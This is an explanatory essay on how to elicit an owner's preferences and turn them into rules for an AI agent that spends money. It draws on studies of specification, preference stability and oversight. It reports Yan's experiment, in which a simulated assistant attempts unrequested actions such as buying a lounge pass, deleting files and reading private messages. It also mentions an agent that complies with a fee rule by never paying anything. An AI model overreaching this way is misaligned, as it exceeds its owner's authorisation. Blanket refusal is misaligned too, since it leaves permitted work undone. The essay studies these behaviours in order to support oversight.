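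Both techniques depend on somebody thinking of the right story. *Obstacle analysis* makes the search more systematic by having analysts take each goal in turn and ask what could stop it from being met. Van Lamsweerde and Letier write in *Handling Obstacles in Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering* that first drafts of goals tend to be too ideal. For example, a journal might aim to get every review back within four weeks, but a request can get lost, or a reviewer can be wrong about the deadline.

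They define an obstacle formally. Let G be the goal, O the possible obstacle and Dom everything known about the setting. O is an obstacle to G if it meets two conditions:

1. {O, Dom} ⊨ ¬G (together, O and the known facts imply that the goal fails)
2. {O, Dom} ⊭ false (O doesn't contradict the known facts)

The second condition rules out impossible cases. For example, suppose an alarm must sound whenever a running device has low pressure. Silence during start-up is not an obstacle to this goal, because the device can't be starting up and running at the same time.

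A set of obstacles is complete if the goal is certain to hold when none of them occurs. Van Lamsweerde and Letier illustrate this with an example based on a real aircraft incident. Reverse thrust slows a plane after landing, and the goal is for it to be available whenever the plane is moving on the runway. The designers assume that the wheels turn whenever the plane is moving on the runway, and they require the software to enable reverse thrust whenever the wheels turn.

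The assumption fails if the wheels aren't out, if they are blocked or if they slide on a film of water. That list is complete only if nothing else can stop the wheels from turning. Analysts can't establish this by logic, so completeness is always relative to what they know about planes.

Once engineers have found an obstacle, they can prevent it, make it less likely, limit the damage, weaken the goal or make somebody else responsible for it. Van Lamsweerde and Letier recommend starting from specific goals that a single person or program can be responsible for, because obstacles to broad goals are too vague to test. They also recommend searching exhaustively for obstacles to safety and security goals, and less thoroughly for obstacles to less important goals.

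### What could defeat the spending rule

The owner who wrote "Do not spend my money without asking" presumably wants money to leave the account only after they have agreed, and wants the services they rely on to keep working. Both goals depend on assumptions, any of which can fail.

| Assumption | Obstacle | Case for the owner to judge | Possible fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent recognizes a payment | A free trial later turns into a paid plan | The agent starts a trial so that it can read one article the owner requested | Treat any sign-up that needs a card as a payment |
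| The charge matches what the owner approved | The price changes after approval | The owner approves a $90 hotel room, and the exchange rate makes it $97 | Allow a difference of up to 10 percent |
| The answer comes from the owner | Somebody else is using the owner's phone | A child approves a $60 game | Require a passcode above $20 |
| The owner can answer in time | The owner is asleep | The storage subscription falls due at four in the morning | Let the owner's partner decide |

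A search for vague wording, like Botender's, could miss the case of the child with the phone, because the agent asked and received a yes, and no phrase in the instruction caused the problem. Obstacle analysis finds this case because it starts from the owner's goal.

But somebody has to state the goals first, and know enough to see how they might fail. A language model can probably supply the fact that free trials turn into paid plans, but not the fact that this owner's child borrows the phone. The analysis also doesn't determine which fix is right, since another owner might want no tolerance for exchange rates, or might rather lose the subscription than let their partner decide.

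### Specification by example

In *specification by example*, a client and the engineers agree on concrete inputs and the correct result for each, then use these pairs as tests. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of an instruction to "remove duplicates" from a list of numbers. For the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, this could mean keeping one copy of each number, which gives 1, 2, 3, 4, or removing every number that appears more than once, which gives 1, 3, 4. One example with the expected output shows which meaning is intended, provided the list contains a repeated number.

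Examples can also test a general rule. Lahiri points out that only the user can say whether a specification is correct, so a system needs a way to compare a proposed rule with the answers the user has already given. The rule should accept every example the user approved and reject the same inputs paired with wrong outputs.

The second check is easy to forget. GPT-4 wrote a specification for finding the elements two lists have in common, and expert reviewers rated it "strong". It required the result to contain only elements found in both lists, with no repeats. An empty result always meets that requirement, even when the lists are identical. The specification should also have required the result to include every element found in both lists.

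Similarly, an agent that never pays anything complies with the rule "Pay a fee only if it is required." If the owner has approved a $3 booking fee, the system can change that verdict from "pay" to "refuse" and test the rule again. The rule allows both verdicts, so it doesn't fully capture what the owner said.

### Finding an input that separates two programs

Examples are more useful when a system chooses them to tell candidate programs apart. A *distinguishing input* is one for which two candidates give different outputs. *Oracle-Guided Component-Based Program Synthesis* (Jha, Gulwani and colleagues, 2010) combined learning from examples with a constraint solver, software that searches for values satisfying a set of logical conditions.

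The procedure starts with a program that fits all the examples so far. The solver looks for a second program that also fits them, along with an input on which the two differ. An *oracle*, meaning any source of correct answers, supplies the right output for that input. That output rules out at least one of the two programs, and the search continues. When the solver can prove that no such pair remains, all the programs it can build that fit the examples give the same output for every input, so no more examples are needed to choose among them.

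Jha and colleagues applied the approach to short programs that manipulate bits and to working out what deliberately obscured malware does. Researchers can use the malware itself as the oracle by running it and seeing the output, but when a person gives an instruction, that person has to serve as the oracle.

A solver can't easily do this for programs in a general-purpose language such as Python. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, instead have a language model write several candidate programs and several tests. Their system, TiCoder, runs every test on every program. If p programs pass a test and f fail it, the test scores

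min(p, f) / max(p, f)

A test that splits ten programs five to five scores 1, one that splits them eight to two scores 0.25, and one that all ten pass scores 0. TiCoder asks the user about the highest-scoring test, which is the halving strategy applied to programs.

For example, one task is to write a function that recognizes lowercase letters joined with an underscore. TiCoder might ask the user whether the function should accept "aa_bb_cc". If the user wants exactly two groups of letters, they answer no, and TiCoder discards every program that accepts that string.

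Fakhoury and colleagues tested this with 15 programmers, nine of whom worked in academia. Participants saw up to five programs and had to pick the correct one or say that none was correct. Each did one task without questions, one in which they first judged whether two tests were right, and one in which they first supplied the outputs for two tests.

| Before choosing a program | Average correctness | Reported mental load (out of 100) |
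|---|---|---|
| No questions | 0.40 | 45 |
| Judged proposed outputs | 0.84 | 28 |
| Supplied the outputs | 0.64 | 30 |

The improvement from judging outputs was statistically significant, but the improvement from supplying them was not. Neither kind of question significantly changed how long the task took.

The experiment favored the questions somewhat. The researchers had selected tests that would eliminate at least one wrong program, so participants who answered correctly had fewer programs to choose from. The researchers had also told participants what the program should do. The result shows that people can judge concrete examples more reliably than code, but not that the examples revealed anything about what participants wanted.

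One task asked for the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6, the answer is 0. Everyone who was shown 0 as the output agreed with it, but half of those who had to give the output themselves wrongly said 3. Fakhoury and colleagues warn that people might also have accepted 3 if TiCoder had proposed it. An owner who is asked "The agent pays the $12 baggage charge. Is that right?" may likewise agree, even if they wouldn't have suggested paying it.

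If a user gives a wrong verdict on a test, TiCoder discards every correct program, so Fakhoury and colleagues consider it essential that users can skip a test. When a simulated user answered up to five questions without mistakes, the share of tasks on which TiCoder's first suggestion was correct rose by about 46 percentage points on average. The gain would be smaller with real users and with current models, which solve most problems this small without help.

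### How a clarified answer gets lost

In TiCoder, the user's answers act directly on the programs. A system that turns answers into written rules adds a step where information can get lost. *Eliciting Specifications* (Allaham, Vempaty and colleagues, 2026) studied this step with 189 small programming tasks. The goal was to write each task's specification in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. Each specification had a *precondition*, which defines the allowed inputs, and a *postcondition*, which specifies what must be true of the output.

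Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the task, identified decisions the task left open and asked up to 3 or up to 10 questions. It then wrote a clarified description in English, which a translator model turned into Lean. Another copy of Claude Sonnet 4.6 played the developer who answered the questions. This copy could see the correct specification but had to answer in at most three sentences and without code.

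| Model that translated into Lean | No questions | Up to 3 questions | Up to 10 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 59.3% | 65.6% | 65.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59.8% | 64.6% | 64.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 63.5% | 64.0% | 60.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, which also asked the questions | 60.3% | 57.7% | 56.1% |

The best result was a net gain of 12 tasks, or 6.3 points, from a pipeline that asked up to three questions. It fixed 24 specifications and broke 12 that had been correct. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about zero to 12.7 points, so the true gain could be much smaller. The losses with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in every role could also be due to chance. Raising the question limit from 3 to 10 increased the average number of questions from about 2.6 to about 7 but didn't improve the overall result for any of the four translators.

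The losses seem to come from the translation into Lean. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 did both jobs, 162 of its specifications were valid Lean with no questions, 147 after up to three questions, and 145 after up to ten. Of the valid specifications, 70 percent were correct with no questions, 74 percent after up to three, and 73 percent after up to ten. Perhaps the answers helped, but the longer descriptions were harder to express in Lean. We can't confirm this from the comparison, because the valid specifications cover a different set of tasks each time. Allaham and colleagues trace the largest losses to postconditions.

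The successes show what a good translation can do. One task asked for the average of two whole numbers, a and b. The original specification required only that

a + b − 1 ≤ 2 × result ≤ a + b + 1

If a is 1 and b is 0, this allows a result of 1, although the correct answer in whole-number division is 0. The questioner asked whether the specification should use a range or an exact division. The simulated developer chose exact division, and the new specification was `result = (a + b) / 2`. In another task, the translator replaced an exact description of a filtered list with looser conditions that allowed a wrong output.

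The owner's policy could go wrong in the same way. Suppose the owner says "Renew the subscription unless the price has gone up", and the system writes a rule that renews only if the new price equals the old one. The owner answered clearly, but the agent will let the subscription lapse if the price falls from $10 to $8. The owner should therefore check the final rule's decisions as well as the English summary of what they said.

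The simulated developer gave some answers that few people could give. In a task about finding the longest shared beginning of two lists, the questioner asked how many separate conditions the postcondition should have, and the simulated developer said five and listed them. The new specification passed. The checker had been unable to confirm parts of the old one, but nobody had shown it to be wrong. Some of the gains may therefore come from wording that is easier to check, rather than from learning more about what the developer wanted.

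### Scenario review at Amazon

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers a form of scenario review in a product that checks AI-written answers against a company's rules. These are logical rules about named variables. When a chatbot answers a question, language models translate the exchange into those variables, and a logical procedure checks the result against the rules. AWS's *Test an Automated Reasoning policy* advises customers to test the rules before testing the translation.

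The system tests the rules by generating scenarios they allow, starting with those most likely to be wrong. Each scenario is a list of values. For a company that offers parental leave to full-time employees after 12 months, a scenario might show a full-time employee with 3 months of service who is eligible for leave. The reviewer gives it a thumbs up if it should be possible and a thumbs down if it shouldn't.

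A thumbs up saves the scenario as a test for later versions of the policy. After a thumbs down, the reviewer explains the problem in ordinary language, for example that employees need at least 12 months of service. The system then proposes rule changes, which the reviewer can inspect before accepting.

A policy could allow the three-month scenario even if its 12-month rule looks correct, because "Employees with 12 months of service are eligible" doesn't exclude other employees. The specification for common elements had a similar gap, because it gave a condition in only one direction. A logical procedure doesn't fill in the missing half, as people often do without noticing.

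AWS recommends testing translation separately, using realistic questions and answers, each paired with the result the customer expects. For example, if an employee writes "2 years", the translation should record 24 months of service, but it might record 2. When such a test fails, AWS advises checking the translation first and changing the rules only if the translation is correct. If the models' translations differ too much, the system reports that the text is ambiguous and shows the different interpretations.

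This kind of review could catch the faulty renewal rule in the owner's policy. A scenario might show a price drop from $10 to $8, no reply from the owner and no renewal. The owner could reject that scenario without reading any logic. But a scenario can contain only the variables already in the policy, so if the policy doesn't record who approved a purchase, no scenario will show the child approving one on the owner's phone.

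## What a reviewer's verdict shows about what they want

When the owner taps "no" on a $12 baggage charge, the methods described so far treat the answer as evidence of a policy the owner already has. Wrong answers mean the system has to ask more questions, but the questions don't change the policy. Many psychologists doubt that people have such policies in advance. They think the owner may have had no opinion about baggage charges until the question appeared, and that a different question could have produced a different opinion.

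### Preferences that form when somebody asks

Slovic (1995) argues in *The Construction of Preference* that people often make up their values in the course of answering questions about them. The paper opens with a joke about three baseball umpires. One calls pitches as they look, another calls them as they are, and the third says a pitch is nothing until an umpire calls it. Similarly, people might report their values with some error, simply know them, or make them up as they answer.

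Much of the evidence comes from gambling. Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein offered two bets to players in a Las Vegas casino. The safe bet gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The long shot gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Each bet was worth nine chips on average. Players first picked the bet they would rather play, and later named the lowest price they would accept for each. They picked the two bets about equally often, but 87 percent of those who had picked the safe bet then put a higher price on the long shot.

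The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit this result. They designed their experiments to address thirteen objections, including that people might behave differently around psychologists, but the reversals still occurred. In a later experiment, about 90 percent of reversals came from changing the question and 10 percent from circular preferences. People who set a price seem to start from the amount they could win and adjust downwards too little. When the prizes were non-cash rewards such as restaurant dinners, reversals fell from 41 percent to 24 percent. Lichtenstein and Slovic, who later edited a book also called *The Construction of Preference*, describe people building preferences on the spot from whatever cues are available, even misleading ones.

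A system could ask the owner "What is the highest fee the agent may pay?" or "May the agent pay this $12 charge for your suitcase?" If people answer these questions as they do questions about gambles, they will think harder about dollars when the answer must be in dollars. The owner might answer $5 to the first question but yes to the second. It would then be wrong to dismiss either answer as a slip, because each may be an honest response to the question asked.

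Part of the reply to all this comes from the same literature. Slovic reports that economists eventually eliminated the reversals in experimental markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Simon et al. (2008) studied how preferences shift while people are making a decision, and found that the shifts had faded a week later in one experiment and within 15 minutes in another. They take this as a sign that people construct preferences to serve the decision at hand. But the preferences went back to where they had started, so people had a baseline to return to. An owner's first answer to a single question may be weak evidence even if their considered verdicts are steady enough to rely on. Researchers can measure how steady those verdicts are by asking again.

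### The same question on ten days

The most careful measurements come from decisions about kidney transplants, a subject far from booking fees. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as the years of life they would gain and how long they had waited. Participants judged 60 pairs a session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger of two studies (52 usable participants), six of the pairs came up twice in every session. The researchers swapped the patients' positions and reordered their features so that people would be less likely to notice the repeats.

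Three of the repeated pairs were easy, and people chose the same patient at least 99 percent of the time. Participants disagreed with one another on the other three, and the average person made their usual choice 86 to 88 percent of the time. Some people always chose the same patient in these pairs, while others chose each patient about equally often. Only five of the 52 participants gave the same answer every time to all six pairs.

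Someone who favors patient A on 86 percent of occasions is less consistent than that sounds. The chance that their answers on two randomly chosen occasions conflict is 2 × 0.86 × 0.14, or 24 percent.

Boerstler and colleagues used each person's answers to estimate how much weight they gave each feature, then scored the patients accordingly. The best predictor of wavering was how close the two patients' scores were, with people wavering more when the scores were closer. Carelessness doesn't seem to be the explanation, because participants had to confirm each choice and went back less than 2 percent of the time. Answers that went against a person's usual choice also took longer than the rest (13.7 seconds against 9.1 for one pair).

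Someone who wavers between two nearly equal patients may just be indifferent, rather than changing their mind. Boerstler and colleagues point out that this is little comfort to the patients, who do care about the choice. Indifference is less of a problem for an agent's owner, because an owner who doesn't care whether the agent pays a $13 fee loses little either way.

The researchers also fitted a separate statistical model to each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Models of two sessions by the same person agreed on 80 percent of pairs, and models of two different people agreed on 73 percent. This gap probably understates how much more people agree with themselves than with others. An artificial participant who followed one fixed rule scored only 89 percent, because 60 answers are too few to determine a model precisely. The models used to compare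 different people also drew on all of each person's sessions, which gave them more data and probably raised their agreement.

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise with 404 people who completed three to five sessions. On average, participants departed from their usual answer 6 to 20 percent of the time, depending on the pair, and more often when the pair involved more trade-offs. With the larger sample, the researchers could also see that people waver in different ways. About a third were steady both in their answers and in the weights they seemed to give each feature, and over time they relied increasingly on the feature they cared about most. A slightly larger group was unsteady in both and kept changing which features mattered.

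The researchers trained a small neural network on each person's choices, and the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the unsteady group than for the steady one. In three of four tests, the unsteady group's networks also got worse as more questions passed since training.

It is unclear what a system should do once it finds a change. Participants who came to rely on fewer features may have been tired, which would make their early answers the ones to trust, or they may have worked out what mattered to them, which would make their later answers better. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't distinguish these explanations, however many choices a system collects, and that it also needs people's reasons.

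### Where the search runs into wavering

This is especially a problem for a method that looks for boundary cases. Boerstler and colleagues observe that close calls reveal the most about where a person draws the line, but that people also answer them least consistently.

In the earlier fee search, the last three questions all fall within a dollar of the owner's $12 limit, and the owner may not have a preference that precise. A sensible system might stop at a range of $9 to $16 and have the agent ask about any fee within it.

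Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, explain that such a search assumes that preferences don't change or depend on the order of the questions, that the system is considering the right kind of rule, and that answers contain limited noise. They simulated a person comparing pairs of options, broke each assumption, and checked whether choosing questions cleverly still did better than choosing them at random.

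In one set of simulations, the artificial person changed their preferences partway through, for example by dropping every feature except the most important one. When the options had five features, a method based on expected information gain usually recovered and again outperformed random questioning. When they had ten features and the change came after 20 or 30 questions, the method was often no better than random questioning, and sometimes worse, because it had based its questions on answers the person would no longer give.

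The information-gain method kept its advantage even under heavy noise when the artificial person had fixed preferences but made mistakes on close calls. The advantage almost disappeared when the person's preferences themselves varied from one question to the next, as they do for the owner whose view of lounge passes depends on mood.

Choosing questions cleverly also helped little when the person decided by if-then rules but the system assumed they added up weighted features, or when they cared about something the system had no record of. The preference "Pay for the suitcase if I've already said I'm bringing one" has both problems. No people took part in these simulations, so they show how much damage each problem would do but not how common it is.

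### Standards that move during the review

In the kidney studies, the hypothetical cases were all of one type and came in random order. Reviewers of an AI system see what the system does, which can change what they expect of it.

In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine industry practitioners use EvalGen, a tool that helps developers build automatic checks on a language model's output. The sample task was to pick out the names of people, companies and other entities in tweets. Participants gave outputs a thumbs up or a thumbs down, and the tool looked for checks that matched their grades. They needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they learned what their criteria were only by grading. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," one said. Shankar and colleagues call the result *criteria drift*.

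Some of the drift was participants wanting to add criteria after seeing a type of bad output they hadn't imagined. This is a good outcome, since edge cases are meant to reveal missing criteria. But participants also reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them at first failed any output that contained something other than a proper noun. After seeing how the outputs varied, they wanted to pass any output in which *most* items were proper nouns.

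They may have realized that the strict version was pointless, or they may have got used to the model's mistakes. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) reports similar changes and raises the same question of whether people are discovering their standards or fitting them to the examples in front of them. Replacing the human reviewer with a language model wouldn't avoid the problem, because a model that writes criteria after seeing outputs may also fit them to those outputs.

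The owner faces a similar problem with generated cases, which are deliberately awkward. A $9 fee looks modest after ten cases in which the agent wastes $60, but steep after ten cases about $1 bag charges. Mixing in some routine payments, in the proportions the agent actually encounters, would give the owner a fairer basis for comparison.

Drift can also make a system look better than it is. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025), scientists rated AI-generated research ideas in two waves. Each scientist also rated a control idea in both waves, so the researchers could subtract any change in that person's standards. If someone rated the control 6 in the first wave and 5 in the second, they had become one point stricter, so an AI idea they rated 6 in the second wave would count as a 7.

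The loop needs a similar control. Suppose the system predicts 80 percent of the owner's verdicts in one round and 90 percent in the next. If the owner has also started approving the same $11 service fee they used to refuse, some of the improvement may have come from the owner's standards moving towards the policy.

### When a rule and a verdict clash

One of the practitioners in the EvalGen study twice gave a bad grade to an output they didn't think was bad, because they wanted to be consistent with their earlier grades. Grading this way makes the data consistent but produces the wrong policy. The participant noticed that a standard conflicted with their judgment, but resolved the conflict without asking which was right.

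Philosophers call doing this properly *reflective equilibrium*, an idea associated with the political philosopher John Rawls. A person compares their general principles with their judgments about particular cases and revises either until the two agree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes this as mutual adjustment in the light of relevant argument and theory. The person may realize from a case that a principle is too broad, or from a good principle that a judgment was a prejudice or an oversight.

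The owner's rule is "Do not offer me extras", but when shown the case of the $15 railcard that takes $40 off a ticket, the owner says they'd like to hear about the card. They could change the rule to exempt extras that pay for themselves on the same trip. They could withdraw the verdict, because they wrote the rule to prevent a stream of messages about bargains. Or they could decide that railcards are part of buying a ticket and were never extras.

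When a verdict conflicts with the owner's rule, the loop always changes the rule. This is a reasonable default, because the owner wrote the rule without thinking of railcards and gave the verdict while looking at a case that involved one. But a tired owner's verdict on the twentieth case isn't obviously better evidence of what they want than a rule they wrote carefully. The system should show the owner both the rule and the verdict and ask which they want to keep.

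Reflective equilibrium brings coherence, but more than one coherent policy may be possible. An owner who sees the railcard first may settle on a policy about savings, while the same owner, if first annoyed by three upgrade offers, may settle on one about silence. This is a serious worry for questions of justice, but it matters less for a person's own spending, since either policy might suit them perfectly well. It does mean that the owner had no real policy on this point for the system to find, and that the order of the questions helped to choose one.

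### Writing rules in advance

The evidence so far concerns verdicts on single cases. A policy also requires the owner to decide about cases they haven't seen, which people are reluctant to do. Yan, whose experiment with a simulated agent came up earlier, tested this reluctance directly in August 2026.

The 113 participants were US residents who didn't work in software. Each began with eight example cases, two in each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private data. For spending, one case was a small, necessary fee for something the participant had requested, and the other was an optional add-on they hadn't requested. Participants chose whether the assistant should act automatically, ask first or never act in each case.

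Everyone then supervised the same simulated day of travel and email, in which the assistant attempted 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the day's tasks, and the other seven went beyond them, which Yan calls *overreach*. Thirty-four participants approved or refused every action. Another 44 saw only the ten actions that a model had flagged in advance, which included all seven cases of overreach. The remaining 35 first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each category, then decided on any actions their rules left to them.

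People who wrote their own rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who approved each action, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 8.1 to 32.1 points. They also blocked 14.5 points less than people who had the model's help, although that difference was no longer statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. All three groups allowed nearly all necessary actions.

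The rules weren't especially permissive. Only 10 of the 140 were "allow", while 114 were "ask" and 16 were "never". The "ask" rules sent 199 overreach actions to the participants, who approved 133. Another 15 ran automatically under "allow" rules. The table shows the share of people who approved each action when the assistant asked.

| Overreach action | Approved every action themselves | Model flagged actions | Wrote rules first |
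|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly about the trip | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |

Participants who wrote "never" for a category got no requests about it, so the last column leaves out the people most likely to refuse. That can't explain the whole gap, because 60 percent of all 245 overreach actions in the rule-writing group went ahead, even counting those that "never" rules blocked, compared with 40 percent in the group asked to approve each action. Perhaps having written a rule made people feel that a request had already passed some check. The experiment can't show whether that's right, because the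 groups differed in several ways at once.

Another weakness is that Yan assigned people to groups at random at first but later recruited more participants only for the rule-writing group, which had fallen behind. The gap between rule-writers and people who approved each action was 25.0 points in the original random sample, so the extra recruits didn't create it. However, that sample contained only 16 rule-writers, and all the participants in the study were spending imaginary money.

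Yan defined overreach by the assigned tasks, so an action could count as overreach even if the person wanted it. Calling the airport counted, for example, yet nearly everyone who got the request agreed to it. When Yan compared what happened with what participants had said about the example cases, the rule-writers did not differ reliably from the people who had the model's help. Writing rules therefore let through more actions that nobody had requested, but there is no good evidence that it left people with less of what they wanted.

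It's also hard to say which of a participant's answers reflected what they wanted. Participants often approved a kind of action they had said "never" to a few minutes earlier. The example case about spending described an add-on or pass without giving a price. The later request was for a $12 policy or a $25 pass, so some participants may have been ruling out something more expensive when they said "never".

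The most useful finding for the loop is that giving the same answer to both example cases in a category did not reliably lead to the matching rule. In 22 instances, a participant said "act automatically" twice or "never" twice, but only 11 of these became the matching rule, and 10 became "ask". In another 66 instances, the participant gave different answers to the two examples. Of these, 53 became "ask" rules, which makes sense because neither "allow" nor "never" would have fitted both answers.

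Those participants had a clear preference about both cases and still wouldn't turn it into a rule. Yan describes this as a gap between preference and commitment. It need not be irrational, since nobody knew what would come up that day, and "never" rules did block 11 actions that the tasks required. A system that treats two refusals as a standing prohibition attributes to the person a decision they may have deliberately avoided.

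### Getting more from each answer

A system should therefore ask some of its questions twice, a few days apart, and change details that shouldn't matter, such as the name of the airline. Clear cases don't need this. Boerstler and colleagues consider a single session adequate when 80 to 90 percent stability is acceptable, and recommend repetition when more is at stake and the questions are hard.

Repeating cases is a better way to measure the owner's overall consistency than to settle any single case. Someone who favors one answer 86 percent of the time will give the same answer twice 76 percent of the time, so a match proves little. But if the owner contradicts themselves on three of ten repeated cases, the system can estimate roughly how much to trust the other answers, and those three cases are good candidates for "ask first".

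The owner also needs a way to say that a case is missing information. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) reports that four interview participants said they needed to know more before they could firmly judge which patient should get a kidney. With only two buttons, they would have had to guess. An "it depends" option is most useful with a space to say what it depends on, because the answer may be a feature the system wasn't tracking. It should also be separate from "ask me first", which can be a policy ("I want to decide each time") or mean that the owner hasn't made up their mind, in which case the system should ask another question.

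Asking people for their reasons can change their answers. Two participants in the same interviews changed their minds about whether a patient's dependents should count when the interviewer asked them why. The question might have interfered with their judgment or helped them improve it. The system can allow for both possibilities by recording the verdict first, then asking for the reason, and then letting the owner revise the verdict. Simon et al.'s results suggest checking again later, when any shift caused by deciding has had time to fade.

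The system can also test the reason an owner gives. If the owner refuses the lounge pass "because I didn't ask for it", they should refuse the railcard too. If they don't, the real reason was probably something else, such as the price.

Finally, the system should ask separately whether an approval should become a standing rule. After the owner approves a $3 booking fee, it can ask whether the agent may pay such fees from now on, and show a few payments that the rule would cover. Yan suggests previews like these, along with an estimate of how often an "ask" rule would interrupt the owner. Another suggestion is to wait until the owner has approved several similar actions, such as messages to the same recipient, and then ask them to confirm a narrow rule. The confirmation matters because the approvals may have been hasty. Salerno and colleagues found that how closely software practitioners check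 an agent's actions depends on trust, time pressure and the importance of the task.

For reversible actions, Yan proposes a short countdown during which the owner can cancel. That would suit a hotel booking with free cancellation, but it wouldn't help with the subscription that renews at four in the morning. An owner who chooses "ask" for renewals has left that case undecided, so the system needs to follow up with "What should the agent do if you don't reply?"

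## Turning verdicts into a policy that a system can apply

After the owner judges a batch of cases, the system needs a way to apply those verdicts to new payments. It can store the verdicts and give each new payment the verdict from the most similar past case. It can also write rules that explain the verdicts, or fit a statistical model that predicts them, as ReQueST did with its reward networks. Even if all three methods reproduce every verdict the owner has given, they can give different answers for a new payment.

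### Five verdicts and a sixth payment

Suppose the owner has judged these payments:

| Payment | Verdict |
|---|---|
| $3 required fee on a train seat the owner requested | Pay |
| $12 charge for a suitcase the owner said they were bringing | Pay |
| $10 storage renewal, due at four in the morning | Pay |
| $11 optional "service fee" | Never |
| $25 lounge pass that nobody requested | Never |

A few weeks later, at three in the morning, a $20 renewal falls due for the web address of the owner's personal site. The address will lapse if nobody pays.

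An agent that reasons from precedents looks for the closest one. That is presumably the storage renewal, which was also a bill that arrived overnight for an existing service, so the agent pays.

A system that writes rules might explain the five verdicts with the rule "Pay a charge if it is necessary for something I have already chosen and costs no more than $12. Refuse all others." This rule fits every row of the table. Renewing the web address costs $20, so an agent following the rule lets it lapse.

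A fitted model could use two features. Let n be 1 if the charge is necessary for something the owner has chosen and 0 if it isn't, and let p be the price in dollars. One model that fits the verdicts is

chance of approval = σ(4n − 0.2p)

where σ turns a score into a probability, as it did in OPEN. The model gives the three approved payments a chance of at least 83 percent and the two refused ones at most 10 percent. Suppose the agent pays above 80 percent, refuses below 20 percent and asks in between. The web address scores 4 − 4 = 0, which is a 50 percent chance, so the agent sends a question that nobody will read until morning.

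The verdicts can't show which of these decisions is right, because each method relies on a guess beyond them. The rule's limit is $12 only because that was the most expensive charge the owner approved, and the owner never said to refuse necessary charges above it. Countless other weights would fit the five verdicts as well as 4 and 0.2. Reasoning from precedents requires a guess about which cases count as close. If closeness is judged by price alone, the nearest case to a $20 renewal is the $25 lounge pass, so the agent would refuse.

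### Deciding by precedent

*Case Law Grounding* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) tested whether precedents lead to better decisions than written guidelines. In its method, software first retrieves the past cases closest in meaning to the new one by comparing their *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. A person or a language model then marks which of the retrieved cases apply, and the decisions in those cases determine the outcome.

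The researchers recruited 35 members of three Reddit communities to decide whether to keep or remove comments. Another 60 people, from two groups with different experiences of toxic content online, rated the toxicity of social media posts. Language models did the same tasks. The aim was to match the decisions each community or group had already made.

Precedents did better than guidelines in four of the five groups. The gain was 16.0 to 23.3 percentage points when people decided and 20.8 to 32.9 points when language models did. In the fifth group, a forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, the differences could be due to chance. Its moderators are lenient even about doubtful comments.

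This comparison favored precedents because they came from the same records as the test cases, while the guidelines were existing documents not written to explain those records. The experiment therefore doesn't show that keeping an owner's verdicts works better than writing good rules from them.

A second result matters more for how an agent should use its precedents. After marking the cases that applied, participants also gave their own decision, which could differ from what those cases implied. In the four groups where binding precedents had helped, these free decisions were not significantly better than decisions based on guidelines. In the lenient forum, only the free decisions did better, beating the guidelines by 20 points.

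An agent whose instructions include the owner's verdicts as examples is in a similar position to those participants, because it can read the verdicts and then decide something else. Chen and Zhang tested free decisions only with people, so it is unclear whether language models would lose the benefit too.

The method also needs enough cases. Chen and Zhang retrieved 15 for each decision, and in simulations with only one or three, accuracy was unpredictable. If the system had five stored verdicts, it would retrieve all of them every time, so its decisions would depend entirely on choosing which ones apply.

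### Deriving principles from choices

Constitutional AI is a training method from Anthropic in which a model uses written principles to judge which of two responses is better. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, run this process backwards. They start with people's choices between pairs of responses and look for a short list of principles that would lead a language model to make the same choices. The aim is to find the constitution c that maximizes

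agreement(p₀, p_M(c)), with at most n principles in c

Here p₀ stands for the original choices and p_M(c) for the choices that model M makes when it follows c. The algorithm has five steps.

1. A language model looks at each choice and proposes several principles that could explain it, such as "select the more polite output".
2. The system groups principles with similar meanings.
3. It keeps one principle, picked at random, from each group.
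4. A language model applies each remaining principle to the choices and says which response it favors, or that it isn't relevant.
5. The system discards principles that don't help to reproduce the choices, ranks the rest by correct answers minus incorrect ones, and keeps the top n.

Each of the owner's verdicts can serve as a choice between paying and not paying, so the same steps could produce a spending policy. But by default, the fifth step also drops any principle relevant to less than 10 percent of the choices, because very specific principles often fail on new cases. If an owner refused to pay one particular company, and that rule covered 2 percent of payments, the policy would leave it out even if the system had found it.

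Testing the principles turned out to be essential. When Findeis and colleagues removed the testing and filtering, performance fell on every dataset they tried.

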